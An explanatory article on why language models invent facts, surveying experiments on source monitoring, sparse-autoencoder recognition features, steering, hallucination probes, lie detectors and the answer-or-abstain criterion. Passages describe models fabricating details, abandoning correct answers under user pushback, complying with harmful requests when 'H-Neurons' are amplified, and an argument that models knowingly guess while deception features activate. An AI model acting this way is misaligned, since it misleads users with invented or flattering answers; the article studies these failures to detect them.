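The transcript shows who introduced the date but not whether the model learned it or made it up, which matters most for nonexistent things. To name the document the date came from, a model would need some link in its weights between facts and their origins. Ordinary training does not provide that link, although developers can add source labels to the training text.

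A model could succeed at one of these judgements and fail at another. It might correctly report that it wrote "1998" itself but be unable to tell whether it had made the date up. A model that had learned a false date from a web page would be right to say that it had learned the date.

### Six models and the words they made up

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested whether six open models can tell words a user supplied from words they generated themselves. The experiments cover only who introduced something into the current conversation. The models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

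The researchers took pairs of related words from DRM lists. In half of the trials, the model received both words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received the first word and a blank, and had to generate a word to fill the blank. It then had to label the second word "external" if the task had supplied it or "internal" if the model had generated it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

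When this judgement came straight after the word, with the word and the blank still close by in the text, all six models identified every self-generated word correctly. Results for supplied words varied much more. When the researchers spread the steps over several turns, Llama 3.3 identified all of them, but Gemma 3 12B identified only 48%, about chance level.

Many of the errors began as copying mistakes. When Gemma 3 12B had to do the whole task in a single reply, it replaced 63% of the supplied words. Once the model has swapped the user's word for its own, the question of who supplied the word has no clear answer. The perfect score on self-generated words may also partly reflect a bias, because most models in this experiment leaned towards answering "internal".

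In the second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the test began. The researchers then showed it only the first word of each pair and asked where the second had come from. In half of the conversations, they told the model after each answer whether it had been right. The table gives the average accuracy across 4,800 conversations:

| Condition | Supplied words | Self-generated words |
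|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 38% |
| Feedback | 57% | 57% |

The higher score on supplied words without feedback, an apparent reversal of the first experiment, could come from a bias toward answering "external". A model that always gave that answer would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own, without distinguishing them at all. One version of Gemma 3 27B came close to this. In 376 of 400 conversations without feedback, it attributed every word it had generated to the task.

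The researchers accounted for such a lean by calculating *d′*, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of word, whichever answer it gives more often. A score of 0 means that the model cannot distinguish them, and a model with a score of 2 and no lean would be right about 84% of the time. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

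Feedback mostly removed the models' lean toward attributing words to the task. Without feedback, they attributed 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own words to the task, a difference of about 15 percentage points. With it, the figures fell to 57% and 43%, a difference of about 13 points, so on average the models were no better at telling supplied words from their own. Ranjan and colleagues, however, interpret the improvement on self-generated words as more than a change in which answer the models preferred. This is true of Llama 3.3, whose *d′* rose to 2.3 after 10 pairs, but the score for Gemma 3 12B fell to about −1, meaning that it tended to give the wrong answer.

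The models' confidence did not predict their accuracy after the delay. In the first experiment, models were more confident when they were right. In the second, their average confidence in right and wrong answers within the same conversation differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended mostly on which model was answering. Llama 3.3 became more accurate with feedback, but even it then tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

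These failures differ from human memory failures because the models' earlier turns, with the blanks and the supplied words, were part of the same conversation, whereas a person tested after a delay cannot reread the earlier pairs. Long conversations may be an exception. The researchers left the context length, the amount of text a model can read at once, at the software's default setting, so these conversations may have exceeded it and lost their beginnings. This is less likely to explain the poor results on the shorter lists, where Llama 3.3 did well on the same task.

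People make a similar mistake on such word pairs, tending to believe they saw words they only imagined, especially when the words are closely related. A related word comes to mind so easily that it leaves few traces of effort, so people mistake it for a word they saw. Relatedness did not make the models' mistake worse. Ranjan and colleagues call its influence on accuracy negligible, but their estimate implies that a pair rated 50 points higher on their 100-point relatedness scale had odds of a correct judgement about a third higher. The models' judgements probably did not depend on how easily they produced a word.

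All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models may do better. But being good at this task doesn't necessarily make a model invent less. Llama 3.3 was by far the best of the six, yet a Llama model of the same size invented meanings for half of the made-up terms in PhantomBench.

### How an invention becomes part of the conversation

When a model writes that a conference began in 1998, the date becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. Documents that give a conference's founding date usually go on to treat the conference as real. If the user then asks who founded it, the most likely continuation is a name, which fits both this general pattern and the model's own earlier sentence. Gemma 3 12B's answer about the "Delta Air train crash" may be a small example of this, since it gave a false location and a second name for the crash that included that location.

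Ranjan and colleagues warn that a model that cannot identify its own output will treat its mistakes as facts from the user. Their results make this plausible, because without feedback the models attributed most of their own words to the task. But the experiments stopped once the model had judged each word's source, so they do not show that a model relies more heavily on a word it has misattributed. They also used ordinary English words and did not test false information.

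Cao and colleagues' experiment offers another indirect sign, since GPT-4.1 accepted far more false pairs near the end of a conversation than near the beginning. By then the text included the model's own earlier answers, and in some of them it had called false pairs "old". The researchers did not separate the effect of those answers from that of a longer conversation.

Writing an answer down can also help a model correct it, as when chatbots printed a fish instead of a seahorse and then apologised. The chatbots could compare the fish with the user's request, but a model that invents a date has nothing similar to check it against.

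Even perfect tracking of who wrote what would not fully solve the problem. A user who believes a date the model made up may repeat it in a question, such as "Who spoke at the first meeting in 1998?" The model would then be correct to attribute the date to the user. The question also presupposes that the date is right, which makes further invention more likely. Chatbots that save information between sessions could carry the error into later conversations. A saved note that the user is interested in a conference founded in 1998 would not include the exchange in which the model made up the date.

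## Signs of recognition inside the model, and detectors built on them

Researchers who have a model's weights can search its internal activity for a difference between facts it learned and details it made up. They can also change that activity and see how its answers change. Neuroscientists had already looked for a similar difference between people's true and false memories.

### Brain activity during true and false recognition

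*True and False DRM Memories* cites a word-list experiment in which a man read half of the words and a woman read the rest. Participants could say which of the two had read the critical lure, although neither had.

Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, showed twelve young adults a video in which two speakers took turns presenting lists of related words. A scanner then tracked blood flow in the participants' brains, a sign of how active each region is, while they judged which words they had heard. According to Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*, true and false recognition both activated the hippocampus and parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, but true recognition produced more activity in the parahippocampal gyrus. Researchers associate this region with context,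 so the difference may reflect memories of the speakers.

Slotnick and Schacter ran a similar experiment with abstract shapes. Participants studied sets of nine similar shapes and later saw some of them again, mixed with new shapes that resembled them and new shapes that did not. They said they had seen 64% of the studied shapes before, 56% of the similar new shapes and 26% of the dissimilar ones. Early visual areas, which are the first to process what the eyes see, were more active when participants correctly recognised a studied shape than when they falsely recognised a similar new one. Later visual areas were active in both cases.

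The early areas also responded when participants saw a studied shape but wrongly called it new. Their activity depended on whether the person had seen the shape. Activity in the later areas was higher when the person called a studied shape old. Slotnick and Schacter found the same pattern in twelve more people. They think participants had no conscious access to the early signal, since otherwise they could have used it to reject the similar shapes.

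Later work supports these findings only in part. According to the review *False memories in forensic psychology*, several studies have linked the sensory cortex mostly to true memories, but differences in method leave a "somewhat vague patchwork" of results. *Evidence of memory from brain data* calls the evidence for this sensory difference "mixed" and notes how much the brain networks for true and false memories overlap. The experiments also average over many trials, so they do not show that a scan could identify a single false memory, whereas a useful detector for a language model has to judge single answers.

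### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model updates the vector for each token in a series of steps called layers. One number in the vector usually contributes to many unrelated ideas, so looking at the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ_j a_j **d**_j

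Here **x** is the model's vector, **b** is a constant, **d**_j is one direction in the dictionary, and a_j is how active that direction is. For any one token, nearly all the a_j are zero. This is a little like describing a chord by the few piano keys that make it up instead of by the shape of its sound wave.

The training program adjusts the dictionary to reduce the squared difference between **x** and its rewritten version, with a penalty for every direction in use. Researchers don't specify what the directions should mean. They label each one afterwards, based on the text on which it becomes active. These labels can be wrong, so careful researchers also change a direction's activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

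### Michael Jordan and Michael Joordan

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of recognition in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took nearly 35,000 players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested whether each model could supply facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. The unknown entities were therefore real rather than invented.

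The researchers then gave every direction a separation score:

separation score = *f*(known) − *f*(unknown)

*f*(known) is the share of known entities on which the direction is active, and *f*(unknown) is the share of unknown ones. A direction that was active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find directions that mark unknown entities, they subtracted *f*(known) from *f*(unknown) instead. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and ranked each direction by its lowest score, so a direction that worked only for films ranked low. They also excluded directions that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

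The best directions were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the scores rose until about the ninth layer and then levelled off. One direction became active on "Michael Jordan", the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another became active on altered versions of these names: "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Every word in "20 Angry Men" is common, so the second direction can't simply be a response to rare words.

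As a further check, the researchers tested the directions on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity directions were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity directions less often.

The altered film and song titles resemble PhantomBench's names. Researchers could measure both directions on names that a Gemma model described as real and on names where it abstained. If false recognition causes the inventions, the known-entity direction should be more active on the names the model described as real.

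### Steering the model towards or away from an answer

To find out whether these directions affect what a model does, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's vector while it works:

**x**_new = **x** + α**d**

They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity direction, the model declined to answer almost every question. When they altered the weights so that it could no longer use that direction, it declined far less often. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent an answer where it had previously declined, as happened with a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

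Google had trained these autoencoders on the base model, before it was trained to be a chatbot. The directions still affected refusals in the chat model, so chat training seems to have used a distinction already present in the base model.

The unknown-entity direction also interferes with recall. To retrieve a fact, Gemma first gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, then move facts about the entity to the position where the answer will begin. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Steering towards "unknown" reduced the weight even for a known name, and steering towards "known" increased it.

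These disturbances were large, about twice as long as the model's own vector. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat model where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, and steered it towards "unknown" at different strengths. With no steering, it answered Berlin. With moderate steering, it said it had no access to such details, and with somewhat more, it said it could find no information about the player. With still more, it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, and then began changing the name to "Leo Barnhart". The direction clearly influences whether the model answers, but the experiment does not show how much influence it has at ordinary levels of activity.

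### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which play much the same role as the directions in a sparse autoencoder. They traced which features increased or reduced the activity of others as the model answered a question.

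The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the researchers gave it the sentence without the usual chat format. When they asked in the chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, its reply was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. Features connected with sport still made it more likely to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger opposing effect.

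Features that respond to almost any prompt in the chat format activated the "can't answer" features, so the model seems to refuse by default and answer only when something suppresses those features. An unfamiliar name strengthened the tendency to refuse. In a question about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

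Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the original model. When they activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be very strong to have any effect. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

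GPT-OSS 20B rejected most of PhantomBench's names but still gave locations for them. The competition between two pushes could explain this, since only a "where" question would add a push towards a place name. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has traced these answers in GPT-OSS.

### A familiar author and somebody else's paper

The default refusal fails when a model recognises the name but lacks the information to answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Claude replied that it could not confidently name one.

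Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Michael Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. Apparently, information about Karpathy switched off the refusal, and the model then chose a plausible paper from his field.

The students in the false-fame experiments also relied too much on a familiar name, but they were wrong about why it was familiar. Claude's stored information about Karpathy may well be accurate, and it lacks only the fact the user asked for. A closer human example is someone who knows which field a scientist works in and credits them with that field's best-known discovery.

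PhantomBench's invented names could trigger the same failure if part of a name activates features for something real. That would fit Jung and Gonen's finding that fabrication is weakly linked to a name's resemblance to real ones.

### Probes that check an answer as the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether a name is invented, from labeled examples of a model's activity. It can use differences in that activity without explaining them.

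Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They asked models for detailed answers on medicine, law, history and other subjects, then had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, search the web for each detail and label it as supported or not. They counted any detail with too little evidence as invented, so a real but obscure paper could be mislabelled.

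The simplest probe gives each token a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

**h** is the model's vector for the token, taken from a layer near the end. The probe multiplies each number in **h** by a learned weight in **w**, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. If a name has several tokens, it gets the highest of their probabilities. A second version, the LoRA probe, also makes small changes to the model itself to improve detection.

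Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of a detector by its AUC, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen invention gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct detail. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the share of inventions caught when the detector wrongly flags 10% of correct details:

| Detector | Long answers: AUC | Long answers: caught | Trivia: AUC | Trivia: caught |
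|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

Semantic entropy, which generates several answers and compares their meanings, takes much more computation than the simple probe. The probe adds almost none, because it uses vectors the model has to calculate anyway. Labelling the training examples takes the most work, and Obeso and colleagues published their labelled examples so other researchers can reuse them.

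The effect of a 10% false-alarm rate depends on how common inventions are. Suppose an answer contains 100 details, 20 of them invented. The LoRA probe would flag about 14 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 correct ones, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be right. If only 2 of the 100 were invented, it would flag one or two of them along with about ten correct ones. As language models invent fewer details, a smaller share of a given detector's warnings will be right unless the detector improves too.

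Developers also have to choose the score at which a detector raises a warning, and *HalluScan* (2026) found that a threshold chosen for one subject can fail badly in another. In its tests, 93% of answers to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions. Thresholds chosen where hallucinations were common rated close to zero on the common-sense questions, by a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right.

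Some of the probe errors in Obeso and colleagues' results may actually be mistakes in the labels. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with Claude on 84%. When the researchers planted errors in text from Wikipedia, their labelling program caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details they had not changed.

The researchers also used a probe to stop an answer and replace it with an abstention. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose as the researchers made the probe stricter, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider this loss too great for practical use.

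### "Hallucination neurons"

Other researchers have tried to trace invented answers to individual neurons, small units within each layer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much each neuron contributed as six models answered trivia questions. They then trained a classifier to separate true answers from false ones, with a penalty that reduced most of its weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero weights made up less than 0.1% of the total, and the researchers named the ones that the classifier associated with false answers H-Neurons.

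They then tested the classifier on questions about nonexistent things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". For comparison, they trained another classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows how often each identified inventions correctly:

| Model | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 57.4% | 86.6% |
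| Gemma 3 4B | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6% | 96.7% |

In most of these models, classifiers trained only on trivia errors also detected complete inventions, so the two seem to share some signs. Llama 3.1 8B is a clear exception. In Mistral 7B, even a classifier using randomly chosen neurons was right in 81% of cases, so the signal there must be spread across many neurons.

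Gao and colleagues also strengthened and weakened the activity of the selected neurons. When they strengthened it, models accepted more false premises, such as that cats have feathers. The models also abandoned correct answers more often when a user challenged them, and complied with more harmful requests. The increases were not steady for every model and task. The researchers call this tendency over-compliance, meaning that a model tries to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this interpretation, the neurons reflect a readiness to answer rather than a sense of recognition, which would fit the high fabrication rates on presupposing questions.

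Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and MedGemma. Detection again worked better than chance, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.97. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 were strongly correlated with neurons the method had not selected. When several neurons carry the same information, the penalty keeps one almost arbitrarily, and small changes to the training examples often changed which one. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

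Switching off the selected neurons had little effect, lowering Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. If the neurons mainly caused false answers, one would expect accuracy to rise, though the scoring may hide some improvement because it counts refusals as wrong answers. The researchers describe the fall as larger than the one from switching off random neurons. But switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the fall may be specific to the selected neurons.

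### New subjects and new kinds of text

A hallucination detector trained on one subject may work poorly on others. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained neuron-based classifiers to detect hallucinations in five small models on each of six subjects, then tested every classifier on all six. The average AUC was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects, not far above chance. They conclude that hallucination has no single signature across subjects.

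The tasks may explain much of this failure. They included judging moral questions, the tone of financial news and the security of computer code, and a wrong moral judgement is not an invented fact. Cavus and colleagues tested transfer between three sets of factual questions, and the detectors scored above chance in every combination. Together with Gao and colleagues' results on nonexistent things, this suggests that detectors transfer better between similar kinds of factual question than between unrelated tasks.

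The length of the answers used to train a probe also matters. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers did almost as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia. When probes trained on trivia were tested on long answers, their AUC was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers. The main probes also worked on mathematical problems, where the LoRA probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUC of 0.88. Wrong calculations usually contain no invented names, so the probes may be learning signs of error in general.

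Several papers try to build better detectors. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adds a few trainable vectors to the prompt, which usually improved detection on familiar sets of questions but clearly helped on only one of three unfamiliar sets. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) alters words in the input and records how the model's vectors change. Detectors that used only these changes transferred better to new subjects when the altered words were keywords rather than random words, by 0.09 to 0.22 AUC in one comparison. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder and links some of its features to particular mistakes, such as replacing one entity with another.

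Researchers disagree about how complicated a detector needs to be. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that simple probes miss patterns that a more flexible network can find. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that true and false answers differ mostly in their average vectors, so a well-trained simple probe is enough. It also reports that the direction between these averages gave an AUC of 0.943 on paired examples but failed to transfer to text that models had generated themselves, where the AUC was 0.477.

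This failure resembles the difference between recognition and recall, since a model may process a false statement differently when reading it than when making it up. But the failure may instead come from the artificial pairs, because Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on natural text from other models.

### Other languages and other models

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested probes on questions with true premises and questions with false ones, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" The probes used the model's activity at the end of the question, before any answer. In the layer where transfer worked best, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate on English and 79% accurate on Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer had more even accuracy across languages, and a linear adjustment that aligned the vectors of two languages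 removed most of the gap. Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns with nonexistent entities in five languages, and across models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The models did not always use this information when they answered. The unused signal resembles the activity in the visual areas of people who still accepted the wrong shapes. On false-premise questions in Vietnamese, Qwen 2.5 7B's success rate rose from 20% to 44% when the researchers hinted that the premise might be false. In English, the 72-billion-parameter version improved from 59% to 72%. But the researchers gave the hint only with false premises, so it may have made the models more likely to reject any premise, true or false.

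Probes can also detect inventions that a different model wrote. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, using a probe to check another model's answers usually lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04. Detectors built on larger models did better, and answers from larger models were harder to check. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate model to read the text, so that users can check a commercial model whose weights they can't see. Its probes look for statements that the supplied material doesn't support. They scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on a new set of questions and answers, but did worse on dialogue and summaries.

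A second model's activity cannot contain a record of how the first model wrote the answer. A probe on the second model may still detect inventions, because that model may have learned enough to recognise real names or may pick up on wording that often accompanies inventions. An accurate probe therefore does not prove that the model that wrote the answer registered its own invention. Steering gives stronger evidence of this because it changes what that model does next.

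### Recognising the name is not enough

Even a perfect known-entity feature would not show whether a model can recall the particular fact a user wants. Ferrando and colleagues counted a film as known if the model got two facts about it right, but the same model might still be unable to name the screenwriter. When a sentence begins with a name, the model also processes the name before it reaches the rest of the question.

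The researchers therefore looked for a second signal at the end of the question. In a Gemma chat model, they found a direction whose activity separated questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong, with an AUC of 0.73. This direction was also active on ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The signal might have caught Claude's mistake about Karpathy, which recognition of the name did not, but nobody tested it on Claude.

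Steering every answer towards "unknown" would not solve the problem either, because it can make the model refuse questions about real things. With the unknown-entity direction added, Gemma refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals on 100 unknown entities, but a fair test would also measure how many questions about real things the model stops answering correctly.

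Detectors would probably wrongly reject rare real things most often. The models in PhantomBench responded to such things much as they did to invented names, and most of these experiments leave them out. Ferrando and colleagues dropped entities that a model knew only a little about, and Cavus and colleagues dropped questions that a model answered correctly only in some attempts. The remaining examples are easier to separate than the questions people ask about a small conference or a little-known paper, so a detector that scores well on them could still reject many real things.

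## False memory or guess: how much evidence is needed before answering

A model whose internal activity separates known names from unknown ones may still answer questions about both. Perhaps it is only guessing about the unknown ones, like a student who would rather write something than leave a blank, and has no false memory of them. A false memory would call for a better way to check where the answer came from, whereas guessing would call for a reason to leave the question unanswered.

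### Scott Alexander's argument

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes the case for guessing in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). His argument has four premises:

1. People who don't know an answer will guess if a wrong answer costs no more than a blank.
2. Training puts a model in this position, because it rewards right guesses and does not punish wrong ones.
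3. The model goes on guessing when people use it, except where its developer has trained the habit away.
4. The model knows that it is guessing, because researchers see features related to deception become active while it makes something up.

He concludes that a model which invents an answer is giving its best guess while knowing the guess is probably wrong. A student could do the same by writing that Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin and citing a historian called John Smith, but most students would be too embarrassed. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, he adds that an earlier draft also compared the errors with Wernicke's, a neurological disorder, but he cut this because he couldn't see how training would encourage errors of that kind.

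Training does penalise wrong guesses, as a reader pointed out in the same comments. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the penalty is the prediction error −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the text actually says. Suppose a text gives the birthday of somebody the model has no information about. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, its error is about 5.9. If it puts 90% on one arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly over the others, its average error is about 8.2. Pretraining therefore favours a model whose probabilities reflect that lack of information.

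The user never sees those probabilities. The software picks one token at a time, so it outputs a single date, stated without qualification, as people usually state birthdays. Alexander's conclusion can still be true despite this correction, because a model can have accurate probabilities and state an improbable date as fact.

Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default, which makes the premise that models guess unless trained otherwise harder to apply to current chatbots. Alexander can reply that developers created this default. But when Claude made a mistake about Andrej Karpathy, his familiar name seems to have switched off the refusal, which is closer to mistaken recognition than to a student's guess.

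### What the lie detector responds to

Only the claim about deception features bears directly on whether the model can detect that it is guessing. That claim probably comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023), because Alexander drew the same conclusion from that paper in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*.

Zou and colleagues gave a model true statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and found a direction in its activity that separated the two conditions. The direction classified more than 90% of new examples correctly. They built a lie detector by adding up the scores along this direction across the middle 20 layers at each token. They observed that the detector reacted to hallucinations as well as deliberate falsehoods.

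In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the detector reacted slightly when a model truthfully said that it had received a D−. At the grade token, the model gave D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. They take this as a sign of potential dishonesty, but the detector may have responded to the model's uncertainty about which grade to print.

*Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* tested a detector of the same design on Mistral 7B. The test included 143 pairs of questions, such as what goes into a Caesar salad and what goes into a "Grinmoss Potion". The detector separated real from invented subjects well, though less well on questions such as who wrote or painted something. But it also reacted when the model wrote fiction, or correctly wrote code or solved simple problems. It reacted when the model subtracted 3 "qubiots" from 10, but not much when the model subtracted 3 dollars from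 10. The post concludes that the detector may respond whenever the model is doing something other than retrieving a fact.

Other lie detectors have similar weaknesses. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable than the true one. In another, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction. Each of the eight existing detectors they examined failed at least one test. A detector that tracks how probable an answer is would react to an invented founding date because no single date is very probable, even if the model had no information about its own honesty.

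Another possible source for Alexander's wording is *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which altered deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. The model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This suggests that the features can influence what the model says, but does not show that they become active on their own when it invents something.

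So the experiments support the weaker premise that a model's activity differs when it has no fact to retrieve. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness. Such a difference need not amount to knowing that the fact is missing, since activity in people's visual areas can differ for a new shape even when they say they have seen it before.

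### Discrimination and the response criterion

In another comment, apparently Alexander's, the writer sees no fundamental difference between asserting something at 99.99999% confidence and at 10%. On this view, a convention about how sure one should be before speaking separates an answer from a guess. Psychologists call that threshold the response criterion and use signal detection theory to distinguish it from the ability to tell two kinds of item apart.

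The theory assumes that each name produces some amount of evidence that it is real. Invented names produce less on average than real ones, but the two ranges overlap. If both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between their averages is *d′*, the measure that Ranjan and colleagues used for source judgements. The model answers whenever the evidence exceeds its criterion *k*. With the average for invented names set at 0,

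share of invented names answered = Φ(−*k*)

share of real names answered = Φ(*d′* − *k*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. Take two imaginary models, one with a *d′* of 2 and the other with a *d′* of 1, and give each of them a lax criterion and then a stricter one:

| | Invented names answered | Real names answered |
|---|---|---|
| *d′* = 2, *k* = 0.5 | 31% | 93% |
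| *d′* = 1, *k* = 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| *d′* = 2, *k* = 1.5 | 7% | 69% |
| *d′* = 1, *k* = 1.5 | 7% | 31% |

At the lax criterion, both models have a fabrication rate of 31%. The model with the higher *d′* tells the names apart well but answers too readily, so a stricter criterion removes most of its fabrications while it still answers 69% of the real questions. The other model tells the names apart less well, so the same reduction in fabrication leaves it answering only 31% of the real questions. The fabrication rate alone does not show which problem a model has.

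Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured something close to this evidence in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply, they took the score of the most likely first token of an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely first token of an abstention. A positive margin meant that the model leaned towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

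The questions came from three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones ask about a passage that lacks the answer. The margin separated the two kinds with an average AUC of 0.81, equivalent to a *d′* of about 1.25. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

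The averages suggest that, on these questions, the typical model wrongly answered some and wrongly declined others because its final margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions only moderately well, not because it guessed at every opportunity. Under the normal-distribution assumption, a model with a *d′* of 1.25 that answers 27% of unanswerable questions would also decline about 26% of answerable ones, so its criterion would be almost neutral.

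Some of the missing information was elsewhere in the model. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small classifier using these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin and reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Changing only the criterion would have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

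### The dispute over word lists

Psychologists have the same disagreement about the DRM task. People may accept "sleep" because they require less evidence for a word that fits the theme, not because they remember hearing it.

Cooper, Shah and colleagues (2024) review the evidence in *Investigating a bias account of emotional false memories using a criterion warning*. Miller and Wolford calculated in 1999 that people used a much more lenient criterion for critical lures, which are words related to a studied list but not on it, than for other words. When Miller and colleagues told participants in 2011 to avoid calling a word old if it seemed related to one of the lists, acceptance of the lures fell from 77% to 46%. If the lures felt equally familiar with and without this instruction, the drop is equivalent to raising the criterion by about 0.84 standard deviations.

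Calculating a lenient criterion from acceptance rates has a well-known weakness, which Wixted and Stretch set out in 2000. The same rates can result from either bias or memory. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, people accepted 84% of lures and 2% of unrelated new words. These figures would result if both kinds of word were equally familiar but people set their criterion three standard deviations lower for lures. They would also result if people used one criterion for every word and the lures were three standard deviations more familiar than the unrelated words.

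The warning also does not establish whether people falsely remembered "sleep" or guessed. Someone who vividly seemed to remember the word could still reject it, because the instruction was to reject related words. Other studies that used different warnings found little or no effect.

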